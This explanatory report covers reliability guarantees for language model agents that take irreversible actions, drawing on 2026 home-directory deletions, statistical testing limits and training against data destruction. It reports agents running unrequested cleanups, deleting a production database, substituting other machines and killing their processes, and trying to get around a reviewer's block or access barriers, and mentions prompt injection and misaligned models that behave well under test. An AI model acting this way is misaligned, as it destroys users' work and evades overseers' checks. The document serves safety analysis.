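# Reliability guarantees for language model agents performing irreversible actions: statistical compliance and formal assurance

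## Irreversible actions and the kinds of guarantee

A language model agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files, querying a database, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions cannot be undone. A reliability guarantee for an agent is a claim about how often it will wrongly take such an action, or about the conditions under which it cannot take one. These claims range from a test score to a mathematical proof, and they differ considerably in what they guarantee to users.

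### Agents and tool calls

A language model computes which text is likely to follow the text it receives. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers with a high predicted score. For coding agents, developers also use automatic scores, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. All this training changes how likely the model is to produce a given output, so it can make a reckless command very rare but does not reduce its probability to zero.

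To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called the harness, which runs a loop. The harness passes the user's request to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, a request to run a command or use an outside service. The harness carries out the call and feeds the result back as new input, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools. According to course slides from UT Austin, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Other software or a person can therefore refuse a call before it runs. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, another copy of the loop with its own instructions.

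### When an action is irreversible

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something of value. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means available when someone discovers the effect. An action can have either property without the other. Sending an email to the wrong customer destroys nothing, but it is irreversible because no one can unsend the email. Deleting a folder is destructive, but it is reversible if a copy that can be restored exists.

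The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it on a Mac or Linux machine without asking for confirmation. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the files do not go to the Trash. The owner can restore the folder in a few minutes if a server holds a current copy, but the loss is permanent if the folder was the only copy. Because the command is identical in both cases, one has to know about the backups to tell whether the deletion can be undone.

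Reversibility can also depend on time. If a service keeps old versions for thirty days, a deletion can be reversed only within those thirty days. Other cases fall between reversible and irreversible. Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes losing a development machine to an agent in August 2026. Many of the files were on the code-hosting site GitHub. Pieces of the others survived in session logs, temporary folders and elsewhere on the disk, and a different company's agent put them back together.

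### The home-directory deletions of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, the investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent was working on a cleanup task when a subagent got the location of the home directory wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the real one. Shumer stopped the process after it had removed a large part of his files.

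Other reports followed. The developer Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups. In a separate failure on July 13, the agent ran destructive tests against the wrong target and erased the contents of a production database belonging to another developer, Bruno Lemos.

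OpenAI's explanation of the file deletions came on July 16 from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, in a short statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. It turns on `$HOME`, an environment variable: a name that the computer's command shell replaces with the path of the user's own folder, where documents, settings and usually the projects themselves sit. Sottiaux described the most common sequence:

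1. The user had switched on full access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. Auto review, an automatic check on risky actions, was off as well.
2. The agent tried to redefine `$HOME` so that it pointed to a temporary directory.
3. The agent then deleted `$HOME` itself, and with it the user's real files.

The second step, redefining `$HOME`, has an innocent use. Many programs write settings into the home directory, and pointing `$HOME` at a scratch folder keeps a test from changing the real settings. Sottiaux's statement does not include the exact commands. One common way this can fail is that the redefinition lasts only as long as the shell session. If the cleanup command runs in a new session, `$HOME` is the real home directory again, and a command meant to delete the scratch folder deletes the real home directory instead.

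Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake" and mentioned a handful of reports. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also said that such deletions are extremely rare and should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that after the fix Codex verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and users can no longer enter full access mode by accident. OpenAI reports that the later model GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

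Agents from other companies have failed in similar ways. Willison (2025) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, a command to delete three project folders and the entire home directory (`~/`). In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a collision between two variables also led Claude to delete a developer's home directory.

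### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and draws its examples from the company's internal incident log.

The first is overeager help, in which the agent works toward the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matching branches, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

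The second cause is honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy. Some cases could count as either an honest mistake or overeagerness, such as when a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete whichever job on the cluster had the most similar name.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, the highest severity level covers actions that are part of a broader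 misaligned plan, and OpenAI had observed none.

By Sottiaux's account, the July deletions were honest mistakes. That seems right about the last step but incomplete. In Kudish's case, the agent made the path error that caused the damage during a cleanup he had not asked for, so overeagerness also contributed. OpenAI had seen the same tendency before release. A user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server), numbered 1 to 3. When the agent could not find them, it substituted machines 5 to 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone. OpenAI attributes this behavior to eagerness to complete the task, combined with a habit of treating any action as allowed unless the user has explicitly prohibited it.

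The list of four may not be complete. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reconstructs a deletion that occurred on August 4, 2026, after a Windows user asked Codex to audit old session files. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions as stored text. The shell interpreted that text as commands and erased the user's home directory. No attacker had planted anything. "Honest mistake" is the nearest label, but few people listing possible failures in advance would have thought of this one.

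A safeguard that simply blocks the action works much the same way whatever the cause, and Anthropic's remedy is the same for all four causes. Predicting future failures, however, depends heavily on the cause. Last month's rate of honest mistakes is a fair guide to next month's if the work stays similar, but an attacker looks for the cases in which the agent fails, and a misaligned model could behave well for as long as someone is testing it.

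### Four kinds of claim

If an agent deletes one more home directory, the kind of guarantee its developer gave determines whether the deletion violates it.

An *observed rate* is a count from a past sample. OpenAI's system card reports one that is relevant to the July cases. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks in an environment that also contained a user's changes and data, placed there to get in the way, and scored how often the model left them intact. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI had relied on extra cautionary prompts to prevent overwriting in earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. These scores cover only those tasks, run that way, and assume little beyond correct grading. Only a recount that gave a different number would falsify them, so they would still be correct if the model deleted a user's data tomorrow.

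OpenAI built the tasks to provoke the error, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that 17% of sessions end in lost data. The tasks also measure overwriting inside a project, which is quite different from erasing a home directory. Small samples also make error rates imprecise. Anthropic tested its action classifier, a second model that judges each proposed tool call, on 52 real overeager actions. The classifier let through about nine of them, or 17% (the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence). Two more misses would have raised the rate to 21%.

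A *statistical guarantee* puts an upper limit on the failure rate beyond the observed sample, either with a stated confidence or on average. In the running example, a developer might guarantee with 95% confidence that fewer than one Codex session in 1,000 deletes files that the user wanted to keep. The developer could support this by finding no such deletion in 3,000 randomly drawn sessions, because if the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. The main assumption is that past and future sessions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probabilities.

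OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in its own employees' coding sessions, and it warns that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company, where use differs. A statistical guarantee allows for some failures, so one deletion would not refute it. A failure rate well above the limit over many sessions would be strong evidence against it, and evidence that the new sessions differ from the old ones would remove its support. The phrases "a handful" and "extremely rare" are not statistical guarantees, because neither comes with the number of sessions needed to calculate a rate.

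A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a system satisfies a specification in every case that the proof's mathematical model covers. A specification is an exact written statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, a natural specification would be that no process started by the agent can write outside the project folder. The default sandbox in Codex is meant to enforce this rule. According to OpenAI's documentation, the operating system restricts write access to the active workspace. If that restriction had been on and working, and the project had been in its own folder, the command that erased Shumer's files would have failed, regardless of why the agent issued it. But a sandbox supports a formal guarantee only once someone has proved that it enforces the rule, assuming the real operating system behaves like the one in the proof.

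A single violation refutes a formal guarantee if it falls within the cases the proof covers. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found no July report of a deletion while the sandbox or approval prompts were on. That is mildly encouraging, though nobody knows how many people were using these protections. However, a later report in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes the Documents folder on a friend's Mac emptying on September 22, 2026, the day Codex was first used. By this account, the sandbox was on and the log showed no command that would explain the loss. Perhaps the app emptied the folder from outside its sandboxed part, or perhaps something unrelated did, and anyone claiming a proof would have to find out which.

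The specification can also miss what the user cares about. If a user starts the agent in the home directory, that directory is the workspace, and the agent can erase it without breaking a rule. A rule about files would not have protected Lemos's database either.

The fourth kind of claim, a *limit on consequences*, bounds the harm an agent can do, regardless of how often it fails or why. For example, the user loses at most one hour of work, whatever the agent does to these files. This assumes that hourly copies exist, that the agent cannot delete them, and that restoring them works. A loss larger than the limit falsifies the claim, and so does a failed restoration drill, so the owner can test it before anything goes wrong. A deletion tomorrow would then be an annoyance, as it was for Kudish. But the limit covers only what a copy can restore, not a leaked password or a message already sent.

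### Five positions

People who build and study agents disagree about where to focus their effort. Most of their views fall into five positions, and a person can hold several of them.

1. Train the model to avoid destructive actions, and measure how often it still takes them.
2. Check each action before it runs, with a human approver or an action classifier that can block it.
3. Bound the risk statistically, so that test results yield an upper limit on future failures with a stated confidence.
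4. Prove properties of the software around the model, so that a forbidden action cannot go through whatever the model outputs.
5. Make actions reversible, with backups, delays and undo functions, so that a failure costs little when it comes.

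## From an average compliance rate to a number of failures

A test of an agent usually yields a compliance rate, the share of test cases in which the agent keeps to the rule. Users care more about how many files or databases they will lose in a year. To calculate that number from the compliance rate, one needs to know how many actions the agent takes and how the failures are spread over them.

### How small rates compound

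Let p be the probability that a single action breaks the rule, and let n be the number of actions in a session. Suppose that the actions are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others. The agent keeps to the rule on one action with probability 1 − p and on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a compliance rate of 99.99% per action, p is 0.0001. The probability of at least one failure in a session of 100 actions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 1%, so about 100 of every 10,000 such sessions will include a failure. When n × p is well below 1, this probability is close to n × p. The table gives the share of sessions with at least one failure.

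| Compliance rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9999% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A compliance rate is almost useless without its unit, such as actions or sessions. If sessions run to 100 actions, an agent that complies in 99.9% of sessions is roughly a hundred times safer than one that complies on 99.9% of actions.

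The expected number of failures is n × p whether or not the actions are independent, and n × p is also an upper bound on the probability of at least one failure. Dependence affects how the failures cluster, such as whether 100 failures occur in 100 sessions or in five. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to chat models and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could produce many failures.

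### What a clean test record supports

The earlier example, in which 3,000 clean sessions supported a limit of one failure in 1,000, is a case of a general rule. If an agent gets through n independent trials without a failure, 95% confidence rules out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

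p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to fellow surgeons reporting operations with zero complications. After 300 operations without complications, a surgeon can claim only that the complication rate is below 1%.

A developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million. For 99% confidence, the number is 4.6 million. If one trial fails, the 95% requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

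The rule applies to harms that a single action can cause. When a harm takes several steps, the same clean record can support very different claims. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an evaluator starts an agent at each milestone of a dangerous task and checks whether it reaches the next. In its example, the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. Each try at a milestone in deployment counts as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the agent can make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it can make only 10. Irreversible damage is probably closer to the second case, because a deleted backup, for example, is still missing when the agent makes its next attempt.

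These figures also hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a typical requirement for such software, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. That implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

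Even if programmers fix each bug as it appears, reaching the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement seen in an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

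Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which updates an observer's prior beliefs on the evidence. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Such an observer therefore needs a billion failure-free hours to establish a median time to failure of a billion hours. An observer who wants to establish a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially have believed in that median before testing.

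The developer's track record could support that belief, but only weakly, as Littlewood and Strigini show. If a method has met the target on all n earlier products, and we start with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the expected chance that the next product will meet it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would justify about 92% confidence in the eleventh, and only if it resembles the others.

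The two arguments rest on similar assumptions. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input, and Littlewood and Strigini assume a constant failure rate per hour. Both treat the software as a black box and need test inputs that represent real use. Relaxing these assumptions generally makes testing harder. For example, if the failure probability changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately at each point.

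This pessimism may not carry over to agents. Butler and Finelli themselves describe an exception, a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. Agents are a bit like this, because irreversible actions are a small part of what they do and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a test session costs a dollar, 3 million sessions cost $3 million, which a large laboratory can afford.

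The amount of testing needed grows with the scale of use. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show that the expected number of failures in N sessions is below one needs 3N test sessions without a failure. For a product with 10 million sessions a day, a promise of less than one expected failure a year would require about 11 billion such test sessions. The developer also has to start again whenever the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards gives evidence that it did not.

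Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is trustworthy.

### Equal averages, different risks

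Two hypothetical agents both fail on 0.1% of task runs. Agent A fails with the same probability on every kind of task. Agent B fails 10% of the time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest.

Someone who runs the same task 20 times with agent A has a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of at least one failure. With agent B, most people will never see a failure, but someone whose daily task is one of the bad ones has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one failure over 20 runs and should expect two. The total number of failures is the same for both agents, but B concentrates them on a few people.

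Running each of 1,000 tasks once cannot distinguish the agents, since either should fail about once. Rerunning the failed task 20 more times can help distinguish them, because agent A would probably pass every time, while agent B would probably fail again. A developer with agent B can find the bad tasks this way and fix or forbid them, but the average compliance rate alone doesn't show that they exist.

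Failure rates can vary with the user as well as the task. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent with simulated users of different personalities. On one task, the pass rate was 100% with some users and 50% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulated conversations across five tasks, so the exact figures mean little.

### Shared faults

Unlike hard drives of the same make, which wear out at different times, copies of a language model will often be misled by the same situation because they have identical weights (the numbers set by training). The July deletions fit this pattern. According to OpenAI, the same sequence of steps recurred on the machines of users with no connection to each other.

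Shared faults do not change the expected number of failures, but they make the actual number much harder to predict. If sessions are independent and each has a 1% chance of failing, 10,000 sessions will nearly always produce between 70 and 130 failures. At the other extreme, every session fails if a single hidden condition occurs, such as a faulty update to a popular tool, and none fails otherwise. If that condition has a 1% chance of occurring, the expected number of failures is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000. Real deployments fall between these extremes, and past averages give little warning of a day when many sessions fail together.

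Shared causes are most dangerous when a harm requires two things to go wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example in which a hidden variable makes every step succeed or every step fail. Two steps that each fail with probability 1% would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if they were independent, but 1 time in 100 with the hidden variable, even though each step's own failure rate is the same.

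Using separately built systems reduces the problem but does not remove it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, which would cause shared failures even if the programmers had not copied each other's mistakes. If version A fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so version B is more likely to fail on it too. The same should hold for two language models from different companies, perhaps more strongly because their training data overlap.

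### Success on every attempt

Benchmarks for agents have begun to measure success over repeated runs. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k of k attempts, while pass@k is the share it completes in at least one. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass^3 is 0.9³, or 73%, and pass@3 is 99.9%. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the others, both are 90%. The gap between the two measures therefore distinguishes erratic agents from those that fail on the same tasks every time, even when their average scores are equal.

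In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on up to 300 tasks, three times per task, including office workflows and consultations with a simulated client. On the tasks that all 14 models attempted, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% at least once and 70.4% all three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed slightly more at least once (82.9%) but far fewer all three times (57.8%).

They then made each call to a simulated service fail with a set probability, from 0 to 0.6, by returning an error message or stalling for a few seconds. For the three models in the main experiment, pass@3 barely changed as the error rate rose, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, and still passed 56.5% of the workflow tasks in all three attempts at the highest error rate. This kind of inconsistency matters little when an agent can retry a failed job, but when an action is irreversible,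 only the attempt that happens counts, so pass@3 is almost irrelevant.

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues also compared an ordinary language model judge with a grading system that adds fixed rules for forbidden tool calls. The judge had the full transcript and the grader's source code, but it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system found. If a grader catches only 56% of violations and misses the rest at random, then zero detected failures in n trials supports a failure rate below about 5.4/n instead of 3/n. This correction is rough because it rests on only 27 cases, but the doubt that Littlewood and Strigini raised about test software clearly applies to agents.

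The broadest study of the subject so far comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
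- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks a constraint, and how bad the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline; they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each model on each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the settings allowed it. They also tested five rewordings of every instruction and, in separate runs, introduced tool faults with a probability of 0.2.

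Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Models mostly handled broken tools well, yet many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Their confidence matched their average success rate better over time, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from those they completed. The most recent models broke constraints much less often, and the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

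The consistency score for each task is (2q − 1)², where q is the success rate over the five runs. Mixed results lower it sharply, so five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that erased the database every time would be perfectly consistent. This is one reason to read the consistency score alongside the safety score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability figure because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

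The finding of slow progress depends on two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-5.6 Sol. The samples are also far too small to measure the rate of rare disasters. If the runs were independent, no violations in 130 runs on τ-bench would show that a model's violation rate is below 2.3%, but the runs repeat the same 26 tasks. If failures concentrate on a few bad tasks, as with agent B, a clean result on 26 tasks cannot even rule out that one task in ten is bad.

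### Forecasting failures that tests did not find

All the methods so far count failures. A near miss also carries information, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use it. A model's answer to a given query varies from one run to the next, so every query has some probability of producing the unwanted behavior, even if it did not do so in the test. They call this the elicitation probability. They read it off the model's own output probabilities where they can, and otherwise sample the same query many times. If the queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

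1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the compounding formula with a different p for each query. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities, and a small test probably won't include them.

The forecast estimates how large those probabilities get. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line, so they fit one and extend it to rarer queries.

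Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then fail with probability 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 with probability of about 2%. A test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would very likely have found no failures.

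Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% did. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

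An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten either way is crude, but it is much more useful than a test record with no failures, which could come from a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The evidence is limited, though. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the queries in both came from the same source. The experiments tested single answers, some of them to multiple-choice questions. For an agent, each sample would be a whole session with tools, which costs far more to run.

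Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If the altered model produces a certain failing output 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the probability of harm for a query. The forecast of Jones and colleagues requires that probability as input. The method can miss a kind of failure that the altered model never produces. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

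Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the straight-line forecast on a harder case, real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behavior was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose as an illustration. They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight out to the rarest queries and that the test set includes the kinds of query that turn out to be the most dangerous. If one prompt in a hundred million sets off a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. When the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no method that uses only the common ones can predict the failure. A developer who had never tested an agent with the sandbox off and `$HOME` redefined would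 have been in that position before July.

They address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the training inputs into a small set and a large one, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small set, and penalize the model for the forecast error. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a chatbot guards a password, and by 14 in a grid world with hidden traps. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for an agent with access to someone's files.

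## First position: train the model and measure it

People who hold the first position want the agent itself to recognize and avoid dangerous actions. A rule can forbid `rm -rf` on the home directory, but no one can write rules for every shared database that looks like a test copy or every vague request to clean something up. An agent with good judgment might handle such cases because it has read the request, the files and the error messages. Its judgment also applies to actions that a sandbox on the user's computer cannot contain, such as canceling an order through a website the agent is allowed to use. That judgment remains when the user has switched off every other protection, as many did in July.

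OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls model alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behavior and says nothing can substitute for it. OpenAI trains the model on many varied examples of how its written principles apply in practice, including how an agent should use common sense. The company wants the model's judgment to carry over to situations that were not in its training.

Holders of this view also point out that measured failure rates keep falling. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort in two tests. After an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When the models met a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so the improvement probably doesn't come only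 from practice on them. OpenAI also found fewer unintended outcomes with Astra in simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous tasks. It warns, however, that a test with no failures does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### What training optimizes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from the second model that predicts people's preferences. Either way, the quantity that training increases is an average, the expected reward:

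J = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y).

Here P(x) is the share of training tasks that are task x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with output y, and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. A rare disaster has a tiny weight in this sum.

Suppose that continuing without asking raises an agent's completion rate from 90% to 92% but destroys a user's work in one task in 10,000. If a finished task scores 1 point and destroyed work carries a penalty of 50 points, the habit gains an average of 0.02 points per task and loses 0.005, so training strengthens it. If the penalty is 500 points, the average loss is 0.05 and training weakens the habit.

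A large penalty helps only if the failure occurs during training, because training estimates the average from sampled attempts. If the model would take some destructive action once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never producing it, and then the penalty never applies. The rate can still fall, since care learned in one situation may carry over to similar ones, and the first position depends heavily on this carryover.

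GPT-5.6 Sol may illustrate the tension between finishing a task and acting carefully. OpenAI found that it exceeded the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, and suspects that its greater persistence is partly why. Rewarding finished tasks could well produce such persistence, although OpenAI does not say that it did. The company advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long jobs.

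### Nonzero probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Lowering a token's score by 10 divides its odds by about 22,000, and lowering it by 20 divides them by about 485 million.

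RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of an output would be proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Any output that was possible before training is therefore still possible after it, as long as its reward is finite.

Even an agent that runs indefinitely may never destroy anything, because the software does not always sample from the full list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95. All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero. A nonzero probability can also be too small to matter. If an action fails with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and agents take 10 billion such actions a year,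 the expected rate is about one failure in 100,000 years.

Cutoffs offer little protection against confident mistakes, though, because they remove only unlikely tokens, and a destructive command can consist entirely of likely ones. If an agent has just tried to point `$HOME` at a scratch folder and is now writing a command to delete that folder, `$HOME` is a likely continuation, so a cutoff would not remove it.

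### Training against data destruction

Developers can train against a rare failure by making the situation that provokes it common in training. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits during a task. For example, an agent might find that a file no longer matches the version it wrote and restore its own version with `git reset --hard`, which discards any changes the user has not committed.

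In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company describes how it trained against this:

1. The agent starts work on a coding task.
2. While it works, a second model plays the user and makes edits that conflict with the agent's.
3. The agent has to deal with the conflict, for example by working around the edits or by reverting them.
4. If it has not reverted the user's changes by the end of the attempt, it receives a reward.

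OpenAI built the overwriting test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 0.83, to measure the effect of this training. GPT-5-Codex, which predates the training, scored 0.66. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75. GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the same training, scored 0.76, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the next scores and introduces a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the simulated user's work alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on both tests for the next model.

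| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: own changes perfectly undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
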